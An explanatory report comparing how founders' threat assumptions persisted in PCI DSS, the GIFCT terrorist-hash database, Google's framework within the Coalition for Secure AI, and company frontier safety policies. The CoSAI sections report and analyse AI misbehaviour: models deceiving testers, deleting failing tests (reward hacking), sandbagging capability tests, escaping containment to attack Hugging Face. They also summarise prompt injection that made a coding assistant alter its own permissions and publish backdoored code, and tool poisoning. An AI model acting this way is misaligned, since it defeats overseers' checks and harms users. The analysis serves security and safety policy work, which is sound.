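Visa approved its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and made it compulsory from 2001, according to *Visa's Digital Dozen* (Franz, 2004), by a security practitioner whose employer had gone through the programme's audit. Online shopping was growing quickly, and customers were nervous about typing card numbers into websites. The programme had twelve requirements, such as installing a firewall and encrypting card data sent over public networks. A business that ignored them could be fined or lose the right to accept Visa cards.

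Visa's *Security Audit Procedures and Reporting* directed auditors to the online systems where a business stored or transmitted Visa card data. The auditors' reports went to Visa, the business and its bank, and Visa classified them as "Visa Secret". Visa could learn how businesses were failing its requirements, but outside researchers couldn't use the reports to look for threats the requirements missed.

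Franz noticed that the programme barely addressed availability, which means keeping systems running. An attack that shut down every till in a shop without taking any card numbers would have been largely outside its scope. This was sensible because a shop loses its own sales when its tills stop working, so it already wants to prevent that. When thieves copy card numbers, much of the cost falls on banks, so a shop may take too little care unless someone makes it take more.

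Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB had their own programmes. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005), a blog post from the time, describes companies having to follow four sets of rules at once. In December 2004, Visa and Mastercard replaced this arrangement with a joint standard, PCI DSS.

Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) has a Visa copyright notice on each page. Eleven of Visa's twelve earlier requirements reappear in this joint standard in much the same words, though in a different order. The other, on keeping security patches up to date, became part of a broader requirement on secure software. The joint standard also covered every business that handled card data, not just online shops.

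Five card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006, and it took over the text of the standard that September. Visa kept control of enforcement for its own cards, according to Visa's *Security Standards*. Merchants could join the council and advise it, but the card companies made the final decisions. The card companies were in a stronger position than Google was with AMP, because most shops needed Visa more than publishers needed a place in Google's carousel.

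### What changed in eighteen years

The council published version 4.0 in March 2022. Its requirements cover the same twelve topics as the first version, according to the Wikipedia entry *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, but many details differ.

| Part of the standard | 2004 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Theft of card data | Theft of card data |
| Encryption in transit | Required on public networks | Required on public networks |
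| Security patches | Within one month | Critical ones within one month |
| Network barriers | Firewalls | Any suitable control, including cloud tools |
| Second login factor | For remote access | For nearly all access to card data systems |
| Password length | At least 7 characters | Usually at least 12 |
| Ways to comply | Mainly the specified control | The specified control or a customised one |

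The rule on login factors came from Visa's programme. It required users connecting from outside to give something besides a password, such as a code from a token. Staff inside the building needed only a password, which makes sense if attackers are outside and the internal network is safe. The council extended the rule to administrators inside the network in 2016, and in version 4 of the standard to nearly everyone else with access to card data systems.

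Version 4's customised approach lets a company design its own control if it can show that the control meets the requirement's stated objective. The assessor then has to devise a way to test it. Companies had been able to do something similar informally from the start. Franz's employer, for example, got several unusual arrangements accepted after its auditors set up discussions with Visa. The customised approach gives companies more freedom over how they protect card data, but the council still decides what they must protect and from whom.

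### Did the inherited structure fit badly?

The assumption that internal networks are safe left card data exposed. In 2008, thieves captured the details of about 130 million cards from Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor that had passed its assessment that spring. They collected the data as it crossed Heartland's internal network, where the standard didn't require encryption.

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may well have been true, because a company can pass an assessment in April and neglect its systems by August. But the standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, and after a huge theft an investigator can usually find one that the company missed. Blaming every breach on noncompliance makes it impossible to use breaches as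 evidence of flaws in the standard.

The council responded to the weakness in 2011 by publishing a separate standard for encrypting card data all the way from the card reader to the processor. Merchants could choose whether to use it, and the main standard still requires encryption only on public networks. Visa may not be to blame for this apparent entrenchment. Compulsory encryption would have forced many shops to buy new card readers, so merchants had their own reasons to prefer the old rule.

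Merchants objected more strongly to storing card numbers. The 2004 text told businesses to store as little as possible, but shops often kept full card numbers for months because banks asked for them when customers disputed payments. In 2007, the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, argued that shops shouldn't have to keep the numbers at all. Visa clarified in 2010 that banks should accept shortened numbers in disputes. Shops that didn't store full numbers wouldn't have to guard them from thieves, but this fix depended on Visa's rules for banks rather than on the council's text.

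Criminals forced another revision by planting code in online shops' payment pages to copy card details as customers typed them, which meant they didn't need to break into the database where a shop stored its card numbers. Since March 2025, Version 4 has required many online shops to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and check them for tampering.

So merchants and criminals both showed that some of the standard's assumptions fit poorly, but neither showed that a different set of twelve requirements would have prevented more fraud. That would be hard to test because the card companies impose the same standard on everyone, which leaves no comparable group of shops using another.

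The best defence of starting from Visa's list is that a shop accepting five brands of card then only had to prepare for one set of rules. Franz also found little in the list that a careful security team wasn't already doing. Writing a standard from scratch might have taken years, while thieves kept stealing card numbers. These reasons justify using Visa's list in 2004, but they don't explain why the rule on internal networks stayed in place after the Heartland theft.

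### How a tool for child abuse images came to be used on terrorism

When a website removes an illegal picture, someone often uploads it again elsewhere. Companies can catch the copies by sharing a hash, a string of digits calculated from the file, instead of the picture itself. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an edited copy no longer matches. A perceptual hash changes only slightly after a small edit, so it can still be used to find the copy.

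PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook developed, turns a picture grey, shrinks it to a standard size and records how the brightness varies across it as a string of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their strings differ. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 positions, while a slightly cropped or compressed copy might differ from the original in 10. A company that counts two pictures as a match when they differ in 31 or fewer positions will catch the copy and very rarely flag an unrelated picture.

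Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020). Hash matching suits these images because they are illegal almost everywhere, whatever someone's reason for sharing them.

Terrorist propaganda is different because a recruiter, a journalist and a human rights investigator may all post the same execution video, and their copies produce the same hash. The method also finds only files that somebody has already identified, so it can't recognise a new speech or a live broadcast. Companies that borrowed PhotoDNA's method therefore also took on an assumption that the danger comes from people recirculating known files.

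Social media companies initially hesitated to create a shared database of terrorist images. In 2016, one technology official predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of it. But European legislators were threatening new laws after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the end of the year the companies had announced a database. In 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which came to run it.

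A member that finds terrorist content on its own service can add the content's hash to the shared database. Other members can check their services for matches, but each decides for itself whether to remove them.

### What the United Nations list left out

The companies had no shared definition of terrorism, so they limited the database to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In a review of the database, GIFCT (2021) explained that they did this "to find common ground". Unlike the card companies, they took their view of the threat from governments at the UN rather than from one member, although they modeled the tool on Microsoft's work.

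The list consisted largely of groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State. By July 2021, organisations on the list accounted for about 93 percent of the database's hashes, and three attacks by individuals accounted for the rest.

GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research arm, explained why a sanctions list could skew the database even if the UN compiled it fairly. A group that commits terrorism gets on the list only if governments agree that it deserves international sanctions. That process works poorly for far-right attackers, who often act alone and leave no organisation to sanction.

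As a result, the manifestos of the men who carried out mass shootings in Norway in 2011, and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019, were still ineligible for the database in mid-2021. The El Paso attacker had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. The database also took only images and videos, while manifestos usually circulated as PDFs. Adding support for PDFs wouldn't have been enough, because the attackers still weren't on the list.

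The case for the narrow list was strong in 2016. The companies feared that governments would demand the removal of their opponents' posts, and the Security Council's list gave them a principled reason to refuse. With a broader definition, they might not have created the database at all. But by 2019 the members had shown that they could agree on an exception within days when they wanted one, and they still took two more years to allow manifestos into the database.

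### Douek's case against content cartels

Douek called arrangements in which platforms remove material together without adequate oversight "content cartels". Her main worry was that cooperation makes mistakes harder to trace. If one platform wrongly labels a news report as terrorist content and shares its hash, several sites may remove the report. Its author may never learn which platform made the decision, and winning an appeal on one site won't necessarily restore the report on the others.

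She also argued that the database extends the power of large companies over small ones. Members don't have to remove matches, but a small company may lack the staff to review them and so accept the larger company's judgement. When a big platform decides what counts as "glorification" of terrorism, it can therefore end up deciding for everyone. Glorification, one of the database's vaguest categories, made up 77 percent of its hashes in 2021.

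Douek didn't want platforms to stop cooperating. Her example of the benefits is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, which Islamic State supporters had begun to use. He couldn't read Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in that language. Even a biased shared database was much better for him than none, because it gave him a more precise way to find propaganda.

Outsiders couldn't inspect the database to count its errors, so she argued from how the system works and from individual cases. She pointed out that GIFCT's first transparency report emphasised how many hashes members had added, a figure that rises whether or not the hashes are accurate. GIFCT has since let members record disagreement with a hash, and it later worked with START, a terrorism research centre, to recommend ways to improve accuracy and transparency, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database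 Review*.

### How attacks widened the database

The first major change followed the Christchurch attack in March 2019, which the gunman broadcast live. GIFCT created a special set of hashes for his material, then a procedure for future attacks. Members could share hashes of an attacker's video if it showed a real murder or attempted murder and was spreading online.

The new rule closely matched the attack that had prompted it. Members had expanded their view of the threat to include a new kind of attacker, but only attackers who made videos. When the El Paso gunman posted a manifesto five months later, it didn't qualify because he hadn't broadcast his attack.

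Criticism led to a broader review. In a human rights assessment that GIFCT had commissioned, many of those consulted thought the database reflected a bias towards Islamist extremism. The riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had also made domestic extremism a more urgent concern, Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters.

When GIFCT interviewed all its members, some feared that using more government lists would add Western biases or help authoritarian governments silence journalists and opposition parties. Rules based on behaviour also had problems, because instructions for making explosives can appear in discussions of fireworks or military training. In July 2021, GIFCT settled on three fairly narrow additions: attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, and links that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged.

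By December 2022, content could qualify for the database through the UN list, an attack that triggered GIFCT's incident procedure, or the new behavioural rules, according to GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). The figures in GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2023* (2024) suggest a modest shift, with hashes tied to particular attacks rising from about 7 percent of the database to 18 percent. Half of those hashes came from a single killing by Islamist extremists in Udaipur, India, so the increase is weak evidence about coverage of the far right.

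Ideology labels could show how far the bias had shrunk, but members had applied them to only 7 percent of hashes, up from less than 1 percent a year earlier. GIFCT had widened its rules before it had this data. The database also held only about 200 distinct texts, compared with 290,000 images. The small number of texts may not be a failure, since there are far fewer manifestos than propaganda pictures.

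The 2023 list of ideology labels included "Far-Right" and "Islamist Extremism", but had no entry for people who commit violence without a political cause. Canada designated two groups of this kind, 764 and Maniac Murder Cult, as terrorist entities in December 2025, according to Sivignon (2026), in *Escape The Void*. A paper from the Council of the EU (2025) describes such violence as a threat that "challenges existing policy frameworks". In September 2026, GIFCT published its own discussion of how to define it.

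GIFCT revised its incident procedure in 2025 and used it 14 times that year, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). By then it had 39 members, including Anthropic. X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, left the same year, so a large company with its own safety staff could evidently leave, though leaving would be harder for a site like JustPaste.it.

### Do threat assumptions outlast technical parts?

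The payment standard gives some support to the idea that assumptions about threats outlast technical rules. Its rules on firewalls, passwords and logins all changed, while theft of card data remained the central threat. But thieves kept stealing card data, so that assumption lasted largely because it was correct. The standard's treatment of internal networks is the best evidence of a bad assumption surviving, but in that case a technical rule survived too.

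GIFCT's history suggests the opposite. Its members began widening their definition of the threat within two years, but they still rely on matching known files. The software was easier to replace than the method. By 2021 the database mainly used Facebook's PDQ, though it also accepted Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a threat assumption changes when evidence reaches people outside the system that missed the threat, and some of those people have the power to demand a response. Banks can discover a breach without a report from the shop, by noticing that many stolen cards were used at the same place. Millions of people could see that the Christchurch video was spreading. The 2021 review also shows that critics can force a change without a new disaster if someone gives them access and publishes their findings.

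AI safety consortia may not get such evidence. If a model deceives the people testing it, the developer may be the only one able to find out. Capability thresholds could also limit the evidence, because developers have the most reason to test for dangers that already have a threshold.

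## Google's framework inside the Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) resembles the card companies' council in that its catalogue of threats began as one member's own document. But Visa could fine a shop that ignored its rules, and Google has no such power over the companies in CoSAI, so if Google's choices last there, it must be for some reason other than punishment.

### From a company framework to a shared map

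Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and spent about a year assembling CoSAI before its launch in July 2024. The summary above the launch post by Adkins and Venables said the forum would "leverage Google's Secure AI Framework". However, CoSAI's founding document, the *OP Charter*, describes the framework as "separate from this initiative" and treats every other member's internal work the same way.

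Both descriptions can be true. Google may have hoped that the forum would spread its framework, while companies such as Microsoft and IBM agreed only to consider it. Members signed up to the charter, not to Google's blog post, so formally none of them had joined to edit Google's text.

Even so, the charter's first projects suited Google. One was to extend SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built, to AI models. Adkins and Venables say Google was already working on this. Another was to write a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. Google had similar material to offer. In October 2024, eleven months before the donation, CoSAI (2024) published a post about the SAIF Risk Assessment, Google's questionnaire for finding weaknesses in an AI system.

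In September 2025, Google donated its finished risk map to CoSAI, where the group responsible for the taxonomy still had a document to write. J.R. Rao of IBM predicted that the donation would "significantly accelerate" CoSAI's work, especially in that group, OASIS Open reported.

### Who votes and who chairs

Each sponsoring organisation has one vote on CoSAI's governing board, and the technical steering committee also has one vote, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. CoSAI's *Leadership Team* lists 44 organisations on the board, including Microsoft, Huawei, universities and small security start-ups. If all 44 voted on a specification, Google would need 11 allies to block it under OASIS Open's special majority rule.

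Google may also have given up its position as co-chair of CoSAI's board. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs, but the newer leadership page lists only Santos as co-chair and shows Amanda Walker in Google's seat.

The technical steering committee oversees CoSAI's four working groups, called workstreams. Its members elected Rao and Anthropic's Akila Srinivasan as chairs in October 2024. Under the committee's rules, which CoSAI (2024) updated in October 2025, each founding or top-tier sponsor chooses one member, while smaller sponsors have no automatic seat. Some seats go to organisations that don't pay, and the committee must pick its board representative from these organisations so that no company votes twice.

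OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software weaknesses, was the first organisation to receive such an offer. *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025) reports that the board agreed unanimously to invite it in March 2025. Google therefore didn't use its vote to keep out the publisher of a competing list.

Most changes to a draft never reach a formal vote. CoSAI's rules favour "lazy consensus", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects, and anyone proposing a major change must allow at least seven working days for comments. Lazy consensus makes it easier for an outsider to fix a small problem than in the committees that Farrell and Simcoe modelled, where nothing happened until one side gave in.

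But a large company can assign someone to read every proposal and object to the ones it dislikes. Committee members who miss two meetings in a row, without notice or a substitute, lose their vote until they have attended two in a row. This rule is harder on a start-up than on Google. Final releases need a majority of the technical committee and then the board's approval, so a founder that had ignored a draft would get another chance to oppose it.

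### What CoSAI kept and what it changed

The table compares Google's framework with CoSAI's version, the Risk Map. It draws on Google's *Risks* and *Controls*, CoSAI's guide to the map, and a set of crosswalks that CoSAI (2025) finished seven weeks after the donation.

| Part | Google's framework | CoSAI's Risk Map |
|---|---|---|
| Component groups | Data, infrastructure, model, application | The same four |
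| Place of the model | One box in the centre | One box in the centre |
| Agents | One box at first, then a separate extension | Detailed components in the main map since October 2025 |
| Risks | 15 | The same 15 in November 2025 |
| Controls | 24, in six groups | The eight with crosswalks in November 2025 all match Google's |
| Roles | Model creator and model consumer | Seven, including model provider and application developer |
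| Crosswalks | None in the lists of risks and controls | To lists from MITRE, NIST, OWASP and Microsoft |

The matching risks are weak evidence of entrenchment, because a group can't be expected to rewrite a list in seven weeks. The four component groups have lasted longer. In April 2026, Srinivasan and Rao described the map as a taxonomy of those four layers and placed it underneath all four workstreams.

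CoSAI's guide also keeps some of Google's wording, including the sentence "We created the Securing AI Framework to help manage these risks", in which "we" can only sensibly mean Google. Members evidently edited Google's document and missed a few places.

The guide also says that the designers considered separate boxes for a model in training, in storage and in production, but chose a single box to emphasise the model's central role. A single box is adequate for theft, since a thief can steal the same file from several places. It is less suitable for a model that behaves well in tests but differently in production, because the map has one box for both.

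CoSAI departs most clearly from Google in how it divides roles. Google divides companies into model creators, which train models, and model consumers, which build products with them. Suppose a hospital rents a model through a cloud service and connects it to patient records with another company's agent software. Under Google's division, the model's developer is the creator, while the hospital, the cloud provider and the agent software company are all consumers, although each controls something different.

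Google does nearly all of these jobs itself, so two roles may have been enough for it, but they were too few for a group that includes cloud companies, agent start-ups and a health insurer. CoSAI's introduction to the map still listed Google's two roles in April 2026, but the guide now has seven.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, published in May 2026, lists eight groups: model providers, data providers, platform providers, companies that run models for others, makers of agent software, application developers, the people who govern AI systems, and users. The difference between seven and eight suggests that the documents are inconsistent, but both give the hospital's suppliers separate duties.

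### Whether the agent components came from Google too

The map that Google donated showed agents and plugins as a single box. In October 2025, CoSAI replaced that box with a detailed breakdown, its biggest addition in the first weeks. If other members designed the breakdown, that would suggest they were already reshaping Google's framework.

Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension to its own map, has nearly the same components as CoSAI's version. Both have a reasoning core, and both place tools, memory and retrieved documents under the heading "orchestration". CoSAI describes the core as the model's ability to "reason about user goals and create execution plans", and Google describes it as the ability to "reason about a user's goal and create a plan to achieve it".

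Two groups would be unlikely to produce such similar descriptions independently, and Google is the more likely source. Its page refers readers to a longer paper on agent security that Google wrote, and Google had donated the rest of the map only weeks earlier. However, Google's page has no date and neither version credits the other, so CoSAI's members could have written theirs first.

CoSAI's members changed who is responsible for each control, but Google probably still supplied the main description of how an AI agent works. By contrast, engineers at other companies redesigned major parts of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

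### A threat model centred on attackers

Google's 15 risks fall into four kinds, depending on who or what causes the harm.

| Source of harm | Risks |
|---|---|
| An attacker | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model theft, deployment tampering, denial of service, reverse engineering, insecure integrated components, prompt injection, model evasion |
| A developer's misuse of data | Unauthorised training data, excessive data handling |
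| A leak or inference, with or without an attacker | Sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data |
| Harmful output or action, with or without an attacker | Insecure model output, rogue actions |

CoSAI's charter has a similar emphasis. Its examples of risks are mostly attacks, and it excludes content safety, including hallucinations and abusive content. The boundary isn't exact, since Google's description of insecure output includes a phishing email, while the charter excludes generating phishing content.

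CoSAI has good reason to prioritize threats from attackers. At a security conference, Srinivasan and Rao presented three incidents from 2025, each caused by an attacker. In one, hidden instructions in a text file made a coding assistant change its own permissions and publish code containing a backdoor. In another, files that looked like ordinary AI models ran malicious software as soon as someone loaded them.

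Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems "can misbehave badly" without an attacker. In Google's framework, most harm of this kind falls under rogue actions, which are unintended actions that an agent takes through its tools, whether accidental or malicious. *Focus on Agents* notes that people sometimes call the accidental kind "misalignment" and attributes it to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing. Its example is an agent that emails private data to the wrong Mike.

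AI safety researchers usually mean something broader by misalignment. A misaligned model may pursue an aim its developers didn't intend, and it may do so competently. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing software tests, and the model learns that the easiest way to deal with a failing test is to delete it. A bank then uses the model to write code, and the model deletes a security test.

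According to Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, the risk of rogue actions enters a system when somebody connects agents or plugins to it. By that account, the problem began at the bank. Google also lists only model consumers, such as the bank, as able to mitigate rogue actions.

Google suggests four specific safeguards: limiting the agent's permissions, asking users to approve its actions, filtering its output and keeping logs. These might well have saved the test, but they would not have helped anyone trace the problem to the training that caused it. Google also recommends some general safeguards to every company for every risk, including red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find flaws. The model's developer therefore still has some responsibility.

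This arrangement suits companies that sell models because their customers must do most of the work of containing the models. But Google also builds many products on its own models, and for those it would have to do that work itself. Google may simply have assigned the safeguards to whoever can install them most easily.

The definition leaves a larger gap because it covers only actions taken through tools. A model can deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities without using tools, and none of the 15 risks clearly covers that behavior. The charter may leave room to add it, since it limits CoSAI to "security risks specific to AI systems" and the board could reasonably decide that a model hiding its abilities qualifies.

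CoSAI's crosswalks also make more sense for attacks. They map rogue actions to tampering and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than intended), two categories in STRIDE, a threat list that two Microsoft engineers wrote in 1999. Both categories fit the OpenAI model that escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, but neither fits the misdirected email, because the agent already had permission to send messages.

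Each risk in the crosswalks also has an entry for the minimum access an attacker would need. The options include AI agents, so CoSAI can record an agent as the attacker. The entry is harder to fill in for an accident.

CoSAI's newer work treats agents as less trustworthy. Srinivasan and Rao describe a new group that compares the risk from agents to an "automated insider threat" and is working on kill switches and AI systems that monitor other agents. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* calls for companies that use highly autonomous agents to test the agents' kill switches at least monthly or after each deployment. It also makes model providers responsible for checking their models' safety, a duty missing from Google's entry on rogue actions.

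Kill switches and monitoring can work whether an attacker has hijacked an agent or the agent misbehaves by itself, so CoSAI can improve protection against a model's own misbehavior without changing the list of risks. The list would still affect what companies record after an incident, and so what they learn about its cause.

### Comparing OWASP's and MITRE's lists

If Google's influence explains the missing risk, lists from organisations that Google doesn't lead should be more likely to include it. The most useful lists to compare are those from OWASP and from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

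OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language models includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or freedom than it needs. CoSAI maps this entry to rogue actions and insecure integrated components. The remedy, as in Google's version, is mostly to remove permissions.

A separate OWASP list covers ten risks from AI agents. Two of them, cascading failures and untraceability, don't require an attacker. The entry closest to misalignment is "goal and instruction manipulation", which concerns somebody else changing an agent's aims. This list also has no obvious heading for an agent that acquired a bad aim in training.

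MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it is even less suited to covering a model's own conduct. CoSAI's main table of ATLAS matches has no entry for rogue actions. CoSAI also found no direct match for four of Google's other risks, including unauthorised training data, because they concern policy more than attacks. Google's list is broader than ATLAS in this respect.

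Trend Micro, a security company and one of CoSAI's top-tier sponsors, observed in 2024 that accidental harm from "rogue AI" often comes from a weakness that is neither a MITRE attack technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. It recommended alignment checks before and after deployment. So at least one influential member knew of a broader approach before Google donated its map.

It is hard to blame Google for the gap, because CoSAI would probably have left out much the same thing if it had started from OWASP's list or MITRE's. Security engineers, who spend their careers thinking about intruders, wrote all three lists. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a separate OWASP project called AI Exchange, includes a general control called "Limit unwanted behaviour", but it sorts threats mainly by where an attack takes place.

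CoSAI's scope is limited for a similar reason, because it promises in its charter to avoid duplicating the work of other organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, where the largest labs discuss dangerous capabilities. Dividing the work makes sense if the two groups share what they learn. But a bank's security team is much more likely to see CoSAI's list than a technical report from the Forum, and could assume the list is complete.

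### Guidance from other founders

CoSAI has also adopted work from companies other than Google. According to CoSAI, Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, a set of security practices for AI coding agents, in February 2026, having released it as open source the previous October. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* extends earlier models from Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit.

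That framework is the best evidence that not everyone in CoSAI has to use Google's four component groups. It divides AI systems into five layers: business use, information, applications, platforms and model providers. But its roles come from the Risk Map, and one of its appendices still refers to the "SAIF Risk Map". The board approved the framework in May 2026, so CoSAI now officially has two ways to divide an AI system.

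CoSAI has also published advice on Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. In January 2026, it announced an "extensive taxonomy" of the protocol's security problems in its *News & Blogs*. Srinivasan and Rao highlight two of the problems the taxonomy covers. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and the model follows them when it reads the description. In a confused deputy attack, someone without access to a file tricks a program that has access into fetching it.

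CoSAI's agent workstream recommends giving each connection between an agent and a tool only the permissions it needs. It also recommends access tokens that expire quickly and work only for a program that can prove it is their rightful holder.

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens that connected the chatbot company Drift's chatbot to customers' Salesforce accounts, and for ten days they copied data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens had no expiry date. If they had lasted an hour and couldn't be renewed without proof of identity, the attackers would have had to steal new ones about 240 times to keep going for ten days.

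Srinivasan and Rao warn that the protocol "is not a safety guarantee by itself", although Srinivasan works for Anthropic and so had a reason to play down its weaknesses. An agent can install a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts, that runs commands on a computer without using the protocol. They recommend a gateway that every agent action must pass through.

The advice may still help entrench the protocol, because a security team with a manual for Anthropic's protocol and none for a competing one has another reason to choose Anthropic's. But CoSAI doesn't control the protocol, and its advice has to follow the maintainers' decisions. In July 2026, the same month the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol, CoSAI (2026) promised a second version of its guidance.

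### Use outside CoSAI

There is little evidence that companies outside CoSAI have adopted the Risk Map. CoSAI's GitHub page has shown 92 stars, a kind of bookmark, for the repository that holds the map, compared with 120 for its work on agents. Stars are a poor measure of adoption, since a bank could build its whole security programme around the map without starring the repository, but the count suggests that software developers haven't been quick to build tools with it.

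The crosswalks should make the map easier to adopt or leave, although CoSAI warns that the matches are its own best effort and that the other organisations haven't endorsed them. In November 2025, CoSAI's list had no counterpart for OWASP's entry on weaknesses in vector databases, which let a model look up documents by meaning. It also had no exact match for misinformation, which the charter excludes.

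OWASP and MITRE already have their own vocabularies, so Google's terms face competition. In April 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange brought several standards organisations together in Washington to start MOSAIC, a project for coordinating their work on AI security. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) urged OWASP to set up the project's website quickly, before another organisation created an alternative. If MOSAIC helps these organisations agree on terminology, the industry's shared terms could come from their negotiations instead of from Google's map.

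CoSAI says it requires contributors to sign an agreement that would allow its work to become an OASIS standard and possibly go to ISO afterwards. This could widen CoSAI's influence, because a company can ignore a map on GitHub much more easily than an international standard that its customers cite in contracts.

### Whether Google's choices are entrenched

The four questions used earlier for QWERTY have different answers for different parts of Google's framework.

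| Question | Four component groups | Two roles | Focus on attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the choice persist? | Yes, in the Risk Map | No | Yes in the list of risks, less so in newer guidance |
| Did anyone try to change it? | Another workstream used five layers instead | Yes, successfully | Trend Micro published a broader view, but no defeated proposal is known |
| What would leaving cost? | Mostly staff time | Nothing, since CoSAI changed it | Mostly staff time, plus evidence about unfamiliar risks |
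| Did anyone know of a better alternative? | Other layouts, but none with proven advantages | Yes, more specific roles | Yes, though its benefits are untested |

The component groups have persisted, with no sign that they do harm or work worse than other groupings would. The two roles fitted other companies badly, and CoSAI replaced them within about a year of the donation. This is strong evidence that members can change what Google gave them, although Google had little reason to resist, since the extra roles don't make its products harder to sell.

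The focus on attackers is the most plausible example of entrenchment, since a member knew of a broader approach and the list apparently didn't change to match it. But there is no evidence that Google or a rule it wrote blocked a proposal to change the list, and perhaps nobody made one. Members may have thought that the Frontier Model Forum should handle a model's own behavior, or that improving controls mattered more than adding a heading.

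CoSAI's finished documents can't settle whether Google's technical choices have become entrenched, because they record what members agreed on and leave out what they argued about or never raised. They wouldn't show, for example, that someone abandoned a draft after a discouraging phone call. It may also be too early to judge, since CoSAI has had the Risk Map only since September 2025. By comparison, more than seventeen years passed between the first payment card standard and version 4.0.

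A member could test Google's influence with fairly little effort by proposing a new risk covering models that behave differently when tested. Under lazy consensus, the proposal would go into the draft unless someone objected in front of the other members.

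## How company safety policies became an industry and legal template

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework for its own models, in September 2023. The policy spread without a donation, a consortium or a vote, whereas Google had to donate its risk map before the Coalition for Secure AI could edit it. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By then, the European Union and California had also written rules under which developers are expected to have them.

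There was no shared base text, so Anthropic wasn't a founder in the usual sense and couldn't vote to protect its choices. Its choices lasted only where other companies and lawmakers kept them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so we can check whether the copies changed with the original.

### The 2023 policy

The policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). Its structure loosely followed the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required.

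| Level | Dangerous capability | Main safeguards due |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as bioweapon information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Security that most criminals couldn't defeat, and expert testing before release |
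| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Under its safety policy, Anthropic would have to treat a model as ASL-3 if tests during training showed that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would then need stronger security before continuing the training, and it couldn't release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

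### Who borrowed from whom

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from outside Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited METR, then named ARC Evals, with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week later and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. It lists five parts of a good policy: limits on capability, protections, evaluation, a planned response if a model passes the limits, and accountability. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

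METR hoped that several developers would adopt such policies within months and that regulators would learn from their experience, though it said regulators shouldn't simply copy the results. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his recollection, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has a reason to believe it, but a practice could plausibly spread this way without a committee.

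The British government was recommending "responsible capability scaling" by the time of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In its Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" without naming them. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy regulators, credits METR by name but not Anthropic.

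OpenAI adapted the structure by scoring four kinds of risk separately as low, medium, high or critical, rather than giving each model one overall level. A model that scored high for cyberattacks and medium for everything else could stay in development, but OpenAI could release it only after safeguards had lowered the cyberattack score to medium.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with "critical capability levels", which are points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges only "the broader conversation" about such frameworks. Anthropic (2026) has since written that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, although OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

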